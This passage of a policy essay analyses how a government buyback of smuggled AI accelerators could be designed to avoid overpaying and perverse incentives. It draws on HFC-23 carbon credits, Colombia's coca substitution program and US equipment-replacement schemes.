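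Paying by performance fixes the cost of each H100-equivalent at $30,000, but that rate makes it very profitable to buy new B200s and redeem them. Apart from the gaming card, every chip in the table costs between $15,000 and $26,000 per H100-equivalent, so lowering the rate to $15,000 would remove the profit from buying any of them to redeem. A flat payment would have to fall to $6,250 per chip to rule out a profit on A100s, and hardly any H100 owner would accept that. The $15,000 rate could still attract some holders, such as the one in the earlier example who feared a raid and would take anything above $12,000 for an H100.

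At $15,000 per H100-equivalent, a manufacturer would receive about $34,000 for a B200 that costs about $6,400 to produce. No definition based on performance can exclude chips made for redemption, because a new B200 performs like any other B200. Excluding them requires separate rules about who made the chip and when.

### Choosing a measure of performance

Performance ratings can be misleading because they can depend on a detail that most officials would never notice. Nvidia rates the RTX 4090, a gaming card, at 165 trillion operations a second if it adds up its results in 32-bit arithmetic, and at 330 trillion if it uses 16-bit arithmetic for that step too. An H100 runs at the same speed either way. The RTX 4090 could therefore count as a sixth or a third of an H100, and at $30,000 per H100 its owner would receive $5,000 or $10,000.

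The RTX 4090 has only 24 gigabytes of memory, compared with 80 for a standard H100, and lacks the fast connections that let data center chips work together on a large model. A program could exclude it by requiring at least 40 gigabytes. But workshops in China have already rebuilt RTX 4090s with 48 gigabytes because customers wanted them for AI. A buyback with a 40-gigabyte minimum would give these workshops another reason to rebuild them.

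A published list of accepted models would be harder to exploit. Engineers would test each model once and set a payment in proportion to its speed on typical AI calculations. The program would pay nothing for an unlisted model, including a rebuilt gaming card, until the engineers had tested it. The list would also have to distinguish between versions that share a name. Nvidia rates the plug-in card version of the H100 at 756 trillion operations a second, about three-quarters of the speed of the version used in its large servers.

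A chip's usefulness depends on its memory as well as its speed. The H20, which Nvidia designed for China under American export limits, performs only 148 trillion operations a second, or 0.15 H100-equivalents. But it has more memory than a standard H100 and can read from it faster, so it runs trained models well. Even at $30,000 per H100-equivalent, an H20's owner would get only about $4,500, which probably wouldn't tempt many to sell. That low payment is reasonable if the aim is to prevent banned training runs, but if the program is also meant to limit how many copies of a model people can run, it should give memory some weight.

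A list of prices by model takes work to maintain and leaves gaps. Accelerators from smaller makers may have unreliable published ratings, and the program could not price them until it had some to test. Until then, their owners would have no reason to come forward. Still, there are far fewer accelerator models than individual chips, and officials would need to set each model's price only once.

### Chip, board or server

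The word "chip" can refer to several objects. A B200 contains two pieces of processor silicon joined in one package, so a program that paid for each piece would pay twice for one B200. Paying by the piece can also encourage people to break things up. The paleontologist G. H. R. von Koenigswald reportedly paid people in Java for each fragment of early human skull, and found they were smashing whole skulls to get more fragments.

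A rule that paid for bare chips would be the easiest to abuse. The cheapest way to exploit it would be to bring in a dead processor or an empty package with a convincing label. Staff can't run a loose processor without mounting it on a board, so they would have to trust the label or do slow laboratory work.

The program should pay only for a complete, working board. An accelerator normally comes on a circuit board with its memory, and staff can test the board in a suitable server. A proper test would catch a board with a dead processor or an older chip labeled as an H100. Requiring a complete, working board would also prevent a repair shop from moving a good processor to another board and redeeming the original.

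Paying a fixed amount for each server would suit owners of whole machines, which usually hold eight accelerators, but people with loose boards would get nothing. The cheapest qualifying server would have one working accelerator and seven dead or missing ones. The program would also buy ordinary processors, memory and network equipment that it doesn't need, unless owners removed them first.

To best track the computing power removed, a buyback program should therefore count each complete accelerator board as one chip if it is a listed model and passes a test showing that it works, and should pay in proportion to the model's speed. Owners could still bring whole servers, and staff would count the working accelerators.

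### What testing would cost

Staff would need to test each board by running a standard calculation that uses all of its memory and lasts long enough to heat the chip up, then comparing its speed with the figure for the model on its label. Switching the board on isn't enough, because a mislabeled A100 switches on just as an H100 does, though it would run the calculation at about a third of the speed. The test should decide only whether the board passes, and the payment should come from the price list. If the payment depended on each board's measured speed, owners would have a reason to overclock their chips, and staff would have to argue over small differences.

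No one has published costs for such a test in a buyback, so this estimate is rough. If a test takes two hours and a test bench holds eight boards, one bench could check 32 boards in an eight-hour day, and ten benches could check 10,000 boards in about a month. If each bench cost $5,000 a day for staff, equipment and space, testing would add about $156 per board, or 0.5% of a $30,000 payment. Even five times that amount would be small compared with the cost of paying for dead boards.

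The inconvenience to holders might matter more. A trial snake bounty in Bengal in 1874 was an "almost complete failure", according to a newspaper that Friends of Snakes Society quotes. In Howrah district, people had to catch cobras alive and carry them for several hours to a government station, for about an ordinary day's earnings. Most areas reported no cobras. The low reward and the season probably contributed, so the trial doesn't show how much the delivery rule mattered. A chip holder would be giving up something worth far more than a day's wages, but may also be afraid to travel with illegal hardware and wait two hours in a government building. The program could bring test benches to holders in vans or, if holders trusted it to pay, take boards in sealed bags and pay after the test.

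## Keeping manufacturers from being paid for new output

Tests cannot tell new chips from old ones, so a buyback needs other ways to avoid paying manufacturers for chips they make just to redeem. The best evidence on how manufacturers respond to such payments comes from climate policy. In the 2000s a United Nations program paid chemical plants to destroy a waste gas, and some seem to have produced more of the gas so they could be paid to destroy it.

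### A waste gas worth more than the product

Plants that make the refrigerant HCFC-22 also produce a little HFC-23, a powerful greenhouse gas with few uses. Plants in developing countries usually released it into the air. Under the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, one tonne of HFC-23 counted as 11,700 tonnes of carbon dioxide, so a plant in a developing country could earn 11,700 credits by destroying one tonne through the treaty's Clean Development Mechanism. It sold the credits to governments and companies in richer countries, which used them to meet their own emission limits. By 2011, the 19 participating projects had received about half of all the credits issued under the mechanism, according to the campaign group Carbon Market Watch (2011).

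Destroying the gas cost as little as €0.17 per credit, and a credit could sell for 70 times as much, according to *Ethically Bankrupt*, a report by the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group. Schneider, Graichen and Matz saw the danger in *Implications of the CDM on other Conventions* (2005), before most of the plants had joined. In their middle scenario, HCFC-22 sold for $1,700 a tonne, credits sold for $10, and destruction cost $0.60 per credit.

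A plant with a 3% waste rate produces 30 kilograms of HFC-23 with every tonne of HCFC-22. At those prices, destroying the 30 kilograms costs about $210 and earns 351 credits worth $3,510, about twice the price of the tonne of refrigerant. Engineers can often lower the waste rate by adjusting the process, but halving it to 1.5% would lose this plant $1,755 in credits per tonne of refrigerant.

China, which had most of the plants, took 65% of the credit revenue in tax. The World Bank, which had contracted to buy credits from two Chinese plants, argued that credits did not bring in more than the refrigerant did, and the Environmental Investigation Agency disputed this. Who was right depends on the year's prices and on whether the tax is counted. But a plant's incentive to raise its waste rate depends on the profit from one more kilogram of waste gas. At $10 per credit, that kilogram would bring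 in about $41 after the Chinese tax and cost about $7 to destroy.

### The safeguards

The mechanism's regulators knew about this incentive and wrote three limits into the rules. The CDM Methodologies Panel's *Note on AM0001 "Incineration of HFC 23 Waste Streams"*, by the technical experts who advised the mechanism's board, sets them out:

- A plant could join only if it had operated for at least three years between 2000 and 2004.
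- It could earn credits only on HCFC-22 output up to its highest yearly total in that period.
- It could claim a waste rate no higher than 3%, or its own lowest yearly rate in that period if that was lower.

The ban on credits for new plants was meant to protect the refrigerant market. Schneider and colleagues reasoned that when demand is growing, the cost of building and running new plants sets the price of HCFC-22. If new plants could sell credits too, HCFC-22 would become very cheap and people would use more of it, although it damages the ozone layer and is a greenhouse gas.

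The regulators based each plant's output limit on production through 2004, but the program became public in 2003, so a plant could raise its limit by producing more in the last year or so. Munnings, Leard and Bento (2016), in *The Net Emissions Impact of HFC-23 Offset Projects*, cite earlier research that found signs that plants did this.

### What the plants did when they could not earn credits

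In *Perverse incentives under the CDM*, Schneider (2011) used the plants' own reports to test whether the limits worked. He found that plants produced significantly less HFC-23 when they couldn't claim credits for it, and that the mechanism's rules seemed to be the main influence on how much HCFC-22 they made.

Carbon Market Watch's *Revision to AM0001 to address methodological issues* (2010), a formal request to change the rules, identifies two of 162 monitoring reports in which a plant had already reached its yearly output limit and could earn no more credits, whatever its waste rate. One was for the Changshu Haike plant in China, whose lowest waste rate before the program was 1.64%. Its rate stayed above its limit while it could earn credits, but averaged 1.1% from December 2008 to April 2009, when it could not, although it was making a normal amount of refrigerant. If the plant could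 have run at 1.1% all year, about a third of its credits were for gas it had no need to produce. The second plant, in Mexico, showed the same pattern.

Two reports are a small sample, and the Methodologies Panel pointed out that the waste rate also varies with the age of the catalyst and how hard the plant runs. But most of the other plants kept their rates at or just above the highest level they could claim. One plant, which had a contract with the World Bank, had a limit of 2.88%. It had told the regulators that it would probably destroy more gas than it could claim, because its past rates had all been above that limit. In the program, its rate was 2.90% in 2007 and 2.89% in each of the next three years. Before the program, most plants' rates had varied much more.

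Output followed the limits too. The panel counted twelve plants that stopped production when they reached their limit, six that went over it and two that stayed under. One Chinese plant made 15 to 20 tonnes a day until it reached its limit, then cut production or shut down, and started again on May 1, the first day of its next crediting year. The World Bank's explanation was that the plants were running close to full capacity, which could be true of some of them but doesn't fit this plant's record.

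This is good evidence that the payments changed how the plants operated. It is weaker evidence that the world made more HCFC-22, because the panel thought the credited plants might have taken sales from other plants. That shift in sales could still have increased total waste gas, since the plants that lost sales were probably newer and had lower waste rates.

### Russia removes the limits

Two Russian chemical plants provide a before-and-after comparison. They earned credits for destroying HFC-23 and another greenhouse gas, sulfur hexafluoride (SF6), through Joint Implementation, a similar program for industrialized countries. Under that program, the host government could approve projects with little international oversight. Two of the plants' three projects at first followed the Clean Development Mechanism's limits, but dropped them in June 2011, retroactively to the start of 2010.

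Waste production rose abruptly that same quarter, to levels the plants had never reached before (Kollmuss, Schneider and Zhezherin 2015, *Has Joint Implementation reduced GHG emissions?*). Most of the increase came from generating more waste per unit of useful product, while output of the useful products changed much less. At one plant, waste SF6 rose from 2% to 16.9% of useful SF6 output (Scientific American, *Carbon-Credits Scheme Linked to Increased Production of Greenhouse Gases*). Kollmuss and colleagues estimate that 28 to 33 million credits were excess, or 66% to 79% of those issued for periods without the limits.

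The limits therefore seem to have prevented a lot of abuse while they applied, though the Chinese data show that they didn't remove the incentive. The Russian records also show that audited documents can be wrong. According to the original project documents, the plants already destroyed some of their HFC-23 before the program. In 2011 the plants declared this wrong and submitted new documents stating that they had destroyed none, which entitled them to more credits. A different auditing firm confirmed each version.

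### Whether the credits did harm overall

Munnings and colleagues, two of whom worked at the research institute Resources for the Future, argue that critics left out the gas that plants destroyed without receiving credits. Plants did this because the limits stayed fixed while the refrigerant business grew. The study compares this gas with the amount the critics counted, for eleven plants in China and one in Mexico from 2006 to 2013. The table gives the results, in tonnes of HFC-23, for the case that the economists consider closest to the real program.

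| Assumed emissions without the program | Credited but not a real reduction | Real reduction but not credited | Net excess credits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 11,484 | 3,507 | 7,977 |
| Middle | 5,926 | 5,941 | −15 |
| High | 187 | 34,187 | −34,000 |

They think the middle row is the most likely, which would mean that the program had almost no net effect on global emissions. But that result depends heavily on how much the plants would have released without the program. They received credits for 41,527 tonnes, and the middle scenario assumes that they would otherwise have released 41,542. It assumes that each plant's emissions would have grown by 4.6% a year until 2008 and then stayed level, which an expert on HFC-23 suggested as reasonable. If that total were really 10% lower, the program would have credited about 4,100 tonnes too many, or roughly 48 million credits. The low scenario is probably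 too low, because it assumes that plants would have installed destruction equipment without being paid, and the economists know of none in developing countries that did.

Schneider's finding that plants produced extra waste when they could earn credits for it is consistent with Munnings and colleagues' finding that the total number of credits may still have been about right.

A chip buyback is unlikely to get a similar offset. Once a plant had an incinerator, destroying extra gas without credit cost it very little. A chip manufacturer would lose thousands of dollars on each chip it handed in without payment, so hardly any manufacturers would do it. A buyback that pays for new chips would therefore probably lose the full amount it spends on them.

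### How the payments ended

The mechanism's board suspended the crediting rules in 2010, after the panel confirmed that they had major loopholes. A later version of the rules cut the maximum waste rate a plant could claim to 1%. In June 2011 the European Union, whose companies were major buyers, banned the credits from its emissions trading system, effective May 2013 (IISD, 2011). New Zealand also banned them. Credited destruction fell to zero by the end of 2014, according to *Increase in global emissions of HFC-23 despite near-total expected reductions* (Stanley, Say and colleagues, 2020).

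China then paid its plants directly. The subsidy was 4 yuan (about $0.65) per tonne of carbon dioxide equivalent in 2014 and fell to 1 yuan in 2019, according to IGSD's *HFC-23 and China Policy Brief* (2024). The subsidy was close to the cost of destruction, so producing extra waste would have earned a plant little or nothing. It stopped in 2020, and in September 2021 China banned plants from releasing the gas. In October 2016, India had ordered its plants to destroy the gas, after nearly three years of letting them release it freely.

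The cuts reported under these measures did not match atmospheric measurements. China reported cutting its HFC-23 emissions by 98% in 2017, and Stanley and colleagues calculated that global emissions should have fallen to 2,400 tonnes that year. But measurements at five remote stations showed global emissions of 15,900 tonnes in 2018, the highest on record at the time. Either plants had not made the cuts they reported, or someone was making HCFC-22 in secret. Emissions were still about 14,000 tonnes in 2023, according to *Emissions of HFC-23 do not reflect commitments made under the Kigali Amendment*.

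Nobody can find hidden chip production by sampling the air. If manufacturers report that they have stopped, inspectors will have to check the factories.

### Who could make accelerators for redemption

Far fewer companies can make an accelerator than can breed rats or print gun parts. If Anyone Builds It, a website that accompanies a book by two leaders of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes the supply chain in its notes to a draft treaty. There are three main steps:

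- **Processor.** TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced processors. Most AI chips use versions of its five-nanometer process, which probably only two or three factories can run. Those factories need extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on silicon, and only the Dutch company ASML makes them.
- **Memory.** Accelerators use high-bandwidth memory, which consists of stacks of memory chips that sit next to the processor. Two or three companies make nearly all of it.
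- **Packaging.** TSMC also joins the processor and memory in most high-end accelerators, and other companies then mount the units on boards and build them into servers.

Nvidia owns none of these factories, so to make chips for redemption it would have to order them from TSMC and buy memory. A smaller company couldn't do that without being noticed, but one with finished processors and memory already in stock might be able to assemble a few thousand boards.

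Making an advanced processor typically takes three months or more, and packaging and testing add several weeks. A company that ordered new chips on the day a buyback was announced would therefore have none of them to redeem for about four months, or longer if other customers had already booked the manufacturing capacity. HFC-23 plants could respond much faster because they only had to change how they ran equipment they already owned.

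China is the main exception to this concentration. Huawei designs AI chips that the Chinese company SMIC manufactures without ASML's most advanced machines. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the American official in charge of export controls, told Congress that Huawei would make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. The number has probably risen since. Even 200,000 new chips a year would be far too many for a buyback meant to collect a few hundred thousand smuggled ones.

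### Finished chips, unfinished chips and new orders

When a buyback opens, manufacturers will have chips at different stages of production, and the program should treat them differently.

Finished chips in a warehouse already exist, so paying for them doesn't cause anyone to make them. But a government can put them under inspection without buying them, as it can with the chips in large data centers, so a purchase would mainly compensate a company that can no longer sell them.

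Unfinished chips are a harder case. Suppose a manufacturer has spent $1,500 on an H100 that will cost $3,320 in total to make. If the government pays $30,000 for working chips and nothing for unfinished ones, the manufacturer will spend the other $1,820 to finish it. If the government instead pays $1,500 for the unfinished chip and scraps it, the manufacturer gets its money back, the government saves $28,500, and there is one fewer working chip to keep track of.

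The program should pay nothing for chips that a company orders after the announcement. These are hard to tell apart from chips that were unfinished at the announcement, since a company could claim that a new order was already in production. Factories keep detailed records of each batch of silicon wafers, so inspectors could copy those records on the first day and list every batch.

### Why market value overpays a manufacturer

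A government that takes private property usually owes the owner its fair market value. This is reasonable for a company that bought an H100 for $26,000, because the payment roughly replaces what it lost. But $26,000 is nearly eight times what Nvidia is estimated to spend on producing the chip. The difference normally provides profit and helps pay for research and software, but spending on research and software does not rise when Nvidia makes one more H100. If Nvidia could make a million extra H100s and redeem them at $26,000 each, it would gain about $22.7 billion.

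The HFC-23 program made the same mistake by paying plants what the reduction was worth to a buyer in Europe, when destroying the gas cost a small fraction of that. *The Curious Case of HFC-23*, by the American environmental group NRDC, recommended paying only "agreed incremental costs", meaning the extra cost of destroying the gas plus a reasonable return on investment.

A ban on chip sales would make market value even harder to define. The only prices left would be smugglers' prices, which have reached five to six times the American price for B300 servers in China. A court could use the last legal price instead. Either way, the law should distinguish between owners who bought chips and companies that made them, because a payment that only compensates the owners could give the manufacturers a very large profit.

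### Stopping or monitoring production before paying

Officials could avoid most of these problems by stopping production before making any payments. The draft treaty's notes on If Anyone Builds It discuss a ban on all new AI chips as a fallback if monitoring proves impossible. Such a ban would leave fewer chips to divert, but people would lose the benefits of using new chips for permitted purposes, and inspectors would still have to check that the factories had closed or switched to other products.

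If production continues, the notes suggest monitoring the memory and processor factories and every later step, including packaging, testing and server assembly. Inspectors could then compare the numbers from each step. Suppose an accelerator needs eight stacks of memory, and a packaging plant receives 800,000 stacks but reports making only 90,000 accelerators. Those would use 720,000 stacks, so the plant would have to account for the other 80,000, enough for 10,000 more accelerators. Some would be defective or still in storage, and inspectors could count them.

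Monitoring should start at least four months before the first payment, so that inspectors can follow one full batch from bare wafer to finished board. They should record the serial number of every new accelerator, and the buyback should refuse any accelerator on that list. The inspectors should come from more than one country. Kollmuss and colleagues concluded from the Russian plants and other projects that oversight by the host country alone isn't enough. A government might also be lenient with a chip company it regarded as a national champion.

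Doing this before paying is important because a threat to refuse payment can be hard to carry out. Calel (2011) shows why with a simple game in *Perverse incentives under the CDM*, a comment on Schneider's article. A company first decides whether to build a polluting plant that would be profitable only with credits. The regulator then decides whether to issue them. The regulator would prefer that the plant not exist, but once it is running, the company will release the gas if refused credits, which is worse than paying to have the gas destroyed. The company expects the regulator to issue the credits, so it builds the plant.

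Officials would face a similar choice if a manufacturer arrived with 50,000 new accelerators and no legal buyer. They might fear that the chips would end up with smugglers if they refused to pay. But unlike Calel's regulator, they could seize the chips. A law that let them seize without payment any chips made after production was supposed to stop would make their refusal to pay believable.

### Excluding manufacturers and their affiliates

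The simplest rule is to bar any company that makes accelerators, and any company it owns or controls, from redeeming them. The rule that barred new HCFC-22 plants from claiming credits was of this type, and it seems to have worked better than the limits on output and waste. Because of this rule, Munnings and colleagues point out, the credits did not lead companies to build new plants, as some people believed. The drawback was that new plants weren't paid to destroy their waste and kept releasing it.

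A chip manufacturer could get around the rule by selling to an independent dealer. Suppose it makes an H100 for $3,320 and sells it for $25,000 to a dealer, who redeems it for $30,000. The manufacturer earns $21,680 and the dealer earns $5,000, and neither has broken a rule about who can redeem chips. Officials could widen the definition of an affiliate to include distributors, server makers and regular customers, but that would also exclude many ordinary owners.

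It would be better to exclude chips by their date of manufacture, whoever brings them in. Officials would check each chip's serial number against the factory's records and refuse any chip made after the cut-off date. Manufacturers would then have no reason to sell new chips to dealers for redemption. The separate rule against claims by manufacturers would still be useful for old stock and for chips with missing or damaged serial numbers, since a manufacturer could produce any number of chips without serial numbers.

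### Limiting claims to past sales

A program could instead let each manufacturer redeem no more chips than it used to sell. This might appeal to a government that wanted to compensate manufacturers for lost business. But the HFC-23 plants aimed to reach their limits, and chip manufacturers would probably do the same.

Suppose a manufacturer sold 60,000, 80,000 and 100,000 accelerators in the last three years, and new rules have cut its sales to 20,000. If it can redeem chips up to its best year's total, it has a reason to make 80,000 that nobody else wants to buy. A limit based on the three-year average would reduce this unwanted output to 60,000. The mechanism's advisers proposed a similar change to the limit on HCFC-22 output, and Carbon Market Watch's *HFC-23 saga continues* (2011) called it an important but insufficient improvement.

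The Methodologies Panel had already pointed out that demand for HCFC-22 could fall below the plants' combined limits, because countries had agreed to phase out most of its uses. The plants would then have a reason to make refrigerant just to earn credits. If a government bans most sales of accelerators, demand will drop much faster, so a limit based on past sales is least useful after a ban, when it is most needed. The limit could still cap the program's total cost as a backup, but it can't prevent production for redemption.

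### Paying manufacturers only their costs

If the government paid a manufacturer exactly what a chip cost to make, the manufacturer would gain nothing by making another. In practice, the two sides would argue about what counts as a cost. A company with an idle factory would want to include wages, rent and equipment, which it has to pay for anyway. If the buyback price included them, each extra chip would help cover those bills, so the company would have a reason to keep producing. Even a 10% return on the H100's production cost of $3,320 would be $332 million on a million chips.

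Nvidia's production cost includes its suppliers' profits, because it covers what Nvidia pays TSMC and the memory companies. If the government reimbursed Nvidia for this cost on each chip, Nvidia might gain nothing, but its suppliers would still make money on every order.

A payment per chip is therefore the wrong way to compensate manufacturers, even at cost. The government could pay a fixed sum for closing or converting a production line, and a separate amount for the unfinished chips that inspectors counted on the first day. Neither payment would rise if the company made more chips. NRDC similarly proposed credits to cover the cost of closing HCFC-22 plants or switching them to other products. Closing a factory also prevents it from supplying smugglers later, as it could if it stayed open to serve the buyback.

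### If a state with its own factories stays outside

These rules depend on inspectors having access to the factories. If China joined an agreement, inspectors could list Huawei's new chips as they would list Nvidia's. If it stayed outside, officials could not reliably tell a Huawei accelerator made in 2024 from one made last month, because the factory could print any serial number and supply matching records. Buying back 200,000 chips at $15,000 each would cost $3 billion, and the factories could make another 200,000 the next year.

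Limiting which models the buyback accepts would partly protect it from paying for new chips. Nobody outside TSMC's supply chain can make a working B200, so a buyback that accepted only Nvidia's models would be fairly safe from Chinese production as long as inspectors could monitor TSMC. The program could exclude Huawei's models, or accept them only from holders whose chips appear in trustworthy records from before the announcement. Holders of unaccounted-for Huawei chips would then have no reason to surrender them.

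Redemption rules wouldn't stop the outside state from making chips for its own use. The draft treaty would forbid members to sell AI chips or chipmaking equipment to states that hadn't joined, and it is stricter about equipment because a factory can add to the supply for many years. Those restrictions could slow how fast an outside state's stock grows. But if its factories made 200,000 accelerators a year while the buyback collected 100,000 elsewhere, the number of chips that inspectors couldn't reach would still rise.

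## Setting a cut-off date before people stock up

A buyback program can refuse chips made after a cut-off date. Setting the date too late will give people who hear about the program time to stock up, but setting it too early will lead officials to turn away buyers who knew nothing about it.

Suppose used H100s sell for $18,000 and a newspaper reports that the government will soon pay $30,000 for each one. Every H100 that might qualify becomes more valuable that day. Let V be a chip's value without the program, P the payment, and p the chance, in traders' opinion, that the program will go ahead. The chip is now worth about

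pP + (1 − p)V,

leaving aside interest and any rent the chip earns in the meantime. At even odds it is worth $24,000, and at one chance in four it is worth $21,000. So a trader who thinks the report is probably wrong can still gain on average by buying at $18,000. Purchases will therefore rise between the first believable rumor and the first payment, and hidden holders who might have sold for $20,000 will wait.

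### What Colombian farmers did after an announcement

The best measurements of this effect come from Colombia. On May 16, 2014, the government and the FARC, a guerrilla army it was negotiating peace with, announced a future program to help poor communities replace coca, the raw material for cocaine, with legal crops. The press release promised "material and intangible welfare conditions" for people affected by illegal crops, and some farmers concluded that they should grow more coca to qualify. *Coca-Based Local Growth* (Marin, Fernandez and colleagues, 2025) attributes this response to the lack of detail about how the program would work.

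According to *The Rise and Persistence of Illegal Crops* (Mejía, Prem and Vargas, 2019), the government's negotiators knew the wording had created a bad incentive. They opposed cash payments to individual growers for the rest of the talks, and the final agreement in 2016 didn't mention any. But the program that began in 2017 did pay growers cash, as the farmers who had planted more coca had guessed it would.

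Satellite surveys found 48,000 hectares of coca in 2013 and a record 171,000 in 2017. To estimate the announcement's effect, Mejía and colleagues compared changes in coca growing across municipalities after May 2014. They ranked municipalities by how well coca grows there, based on altitude, soil and rainfall. They then estimated each municipality's chance of being in the program from its poverty and history of coca growing, the two criteria farmers could find in the press release. If farmers were planting in the hope of payment, coca should have spread fastest where it grew well and payment was likely.

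Before the announcement, coca growing had followed similar trends in all these municipalities. Afterward, a municipality one standard deviation above average in suitability gained an extra 0.30 hectares of coca per 1,000 hectares of land, slightly more than the average municipality had grown before. A municipality whose chance of selection was 5.5% instead of the average 5% gained an extra 0.14 hectares.

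The estimates barely changed when Mejía and colleagues accounted for how heavily each municipality had been sprayed, although many people blamed the increase on the government's decision in 2015 to stop spraying coca with herbicide from planes. Coca also spread in national parks and other protected areas, where the government hadn't allowed spraying even before 2015. The effect there was about half as large as elsewhere, relative to the amount of coca grown before, perhaps because park rangers report illegal activity.

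Other explanations are harder to rule out. Juan Manuel Santos, the president at the time, later admitted that the announcement had created a "perverse stimulus". But he also blamed a weaker peso, which made drug trafficking more profitable, and a lower gold price, which made coca more attractive compared with mining, as Mejía, Prem and Vargas (2019) note in a summary of their research. Both changes would have encouraged planting most where coca grows well. The study is therefore stronger evidence that the announcement increased planting than of the size of the increase. In *Incentives war*, Gelvez and Angarita Serrano (2024) also conclude that announcing the program increased coca growing.

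The payments themselves worked well where farmers received them. In *One Step Ahead of the Law*, Ladino, Saavedra and Wiesner (2019) divided the land into one-kilometer squares and compared coca growing with payment records. Recipients cut their coca by 94% from the average before the program. Coca fell by a similar amount in neighboring squares that the program hadn't targeted.

These cuts were still smaller than the increase between the announcement and the first payments. The journal version of *One step ahead of the law* (2021) estimates that planting coca to qualify halved the program's effectiveness. It also finds that the policy increased coca growing overall, because the government was too weak to run the program in every region. By mid-2019, more than 100,000 families had joined and the program had cleared over 30,000 hectares, about a quarter of the area farmers had added since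 2013.

Later results were worse. Families were supposed to receive all their support within two years, but after seven years the government had kept few of its promises, according to Mongabay's *Colombia's coca substitution program failing to help farmers or slow deforestation* (2024). Coca covered 230,000 hectares by the end of 2022, though the 2014 announcement can't explain all of that, since armed groups had moved into many coca areas by then.

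Chip traders would probably react faster than the farmers did, as B300 sellers showed after the US rule change in November 2026. But a new order takes about four months to fill, so a leak shortly before launch would mostly lead people to buy existing chips. A program that needs a law and a budget may well be debated publicly for a year, which would also give people time to order new chips.

### How other programs chose their dates

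Colombia set its cut-off date too late. Presidencia de la República's *Decreto-Ley 896 de 2017* (2017), which created the program, excluded families who had planted coca after July 10, 2016. That date was almost 26 months after the announcement, so a family that planted coca in 2015 hoping to be paid could still qualify.

The date was also hard to check. The decree doesn't say how a family should prove when it planted, and the yearly satellite survey relied mostly on images taken between November and February. If a field appeared between one winter's images and the next, officials couldn't tell from the images whether the farmer had planted it before or after July 10. Mejía and colleagues recommend that such programs first measure how much of the crop already exists in each very small area.

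A university and a legal research center asked Colombia's Constitutional Court to strike out the cut-off date, according to the ruling, Corte Constitucional's *Sentencia 493 de 2017* (2017). The court upheld the whole decree, but one judge, Alberto Rojas Ríos, objected that the government had given no reason for choosing the date and that it didn't match the signing of the peace agreement, according to Corte Constitucional's *Comunicado Sentencia C-493/17* (2017). He preferred December 1, 2016, the day after Congress ratified the agreement, which would have let in even more new coca. Officials running a chip buyback could avoid his objection by tying the date to a specific event and explaining the choice.

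The United States has a program much closer to a chip buyback. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telecommunications, has about $5 billion to pay smaller phone and internet companies to remove, replace and destroy equipment made by the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE. According to the FCC's guide for applicants, *Secure and Trusted Communications Networks Reimbursement Program* (2026), a company can claim only for equipment it obtained by June 30, 2020.

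The law behind the program took effect on March 12, 2020 (FCC 2020), so the cut-off left companies three and a half months to buy equipment that the government might pay them to remove. The law originally set the cut-off in August 2018, but the FCC (2021) changed it after Congress amended the law. Traders will give less weight to a strict date if they expect a legislature to relax it.

A company would have gained little by stocking up on Huawei equipment, because the program reimburses reasonable costs and doesn't pay a bounty for each item. A buyback that paid $30,000 per chip would reward stocking up, so it could not safely leave the same gap before its cut-off date.

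Applicants to the telecom program must list each item's make and model, its location, the date they obtained it and, if available, its serial number. They can support this with inventories, dated invoices, network diagrams or photographs, though a photograph that shows the equipment exists is weak evidence of when the company bought it. The FCC's disposal rule also requires companies to destroy the equipment so that it can never work again, and to keep documents that prove they did. In June 2026, six years after the cut-off date, companies still had to file progress reports every 90 days, according to the FCC's *Wireline Competition Bureau Reminds Rip-and-Replace Program Recipients of Their June 29, 2026* (2026). Records used to apply a cut-off date may therefore have to last for many years.

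The American car scrappage program of 2009, often called Cash for Clunkers, gave people money toward a more efficient car if they traded in an old one for scrap. Its cut-off date depended on when the owner traded in the old car. The owner had to have registered and insured it continuously for the year before the trade-in, according to the rule's text on CustomsMobile, a website that reprints federal regulations. Dealers sent in copies of the title, registration and insurance documents. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration planned to reimburse them only after these showed that the trade was eligible and that the dealer had disposed of the car properly (NHTSA (2009)).

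Insurance is useful evidence because the insurer keeps its own dated record of the car. A person who bought a wreck to trade it in the next week could forge an insurance card, but the card wouldn't match the insurer's files. The requirement would have excluded some honest owners in New Hampshire and Wisconsin, where the law didn't require insurance. The agency exempted cars from those two states in August 2009, according to Vehicle Remarketing (2009).

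A one-year ownership rule worked for a program that ran for a single summer. In a chip buyback that stayed open for three years, a trader could buy an H100 in the first month, keep it for a year and then redeem it. The trader could also earn about $11,000 by renting it out during that year, under the rent and costs assumed earlier. Requiring ownership since before a fixed date would prevent this.

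The World Bank's resettlement standard, which covers people who have to move for projects such as dams, ties the cut-off date to a census. Officials record who lives in the area and publicize the date, and the government doesn't have to compensate people who move in afterward. A household's entry in the census is its main proof that it lived there before the cut-off. People who hear about a dam early can still move in before the count, so the census has to happen quickly. Officials can take a similar census of chips whose locations they know, but not of hidden ones.

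### Manufacturing date or acquisition date

A buyback could require that a chip was made by the cut-off date, or that the claimant acquired it by then. The table lists the records that could show when a chip was made or acquired.

| Record | What it can show | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Serial number | When the factory made the chip | Owners can remove or swap labels, and the manufacturer has to share its records |
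| Invoice | When someone bought the chip, and the price | Buyer and seller can backdate it, and smuggled chips may not have one |
| Customs entry | When a shipment crossed the border | It may not list individual chips, and smugglers can lie about the contents |
| Data-center log | That the chip was running on a certain day | The owner can edit it, and a chip in storage leaves no log |

A manufacturing date is usually easier to check. The factory keeps its own records, so a false label would have to match a real chip made before the cut-off. Staff can also read identifying numbers from the hardware during the test every chip must pass. On an H100, they can also verify the secret cryptographic key that Nvidia builds into each chip, which is much harder to copy than a label.

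Proof of when a chip was acquired comes mostly from documents the claimant supplies. Officials could ask for a matching bank transfer or tax record, and large companies would usually have one. People who paid cash for smuggled H100s in 2024 probably wouldn't, and they are the holders the program most needs to reach. Requiring these records would also rule out anonymous surrender.

A cut-off based on manufacturing date doesn't stop traders from buying old chips to redeem. An H100 made in 2023 would qualify even if a trader bought it from a registered data center the day before the buyback opened. Officials could prevent most of this by listing the chips whose locations they knew on the cut-off date. Manufacturers, cloud companies and other registered owners would supply the serial numbers, and officials would refuse to buy back any chip on the list. If the government wanted to pay registered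 owners, it could do so separately.

The burden of proof would fall on officials, who would only check that a chip was old enough and not on their list of registered chips. The holder wouldn't have to show how long it had been hidden. Investigators could also use the list to trace a refused chip to the data center that sold it. The list would reduce the problem but not end it, because traders could still buy old chips from small owners who had never registered.

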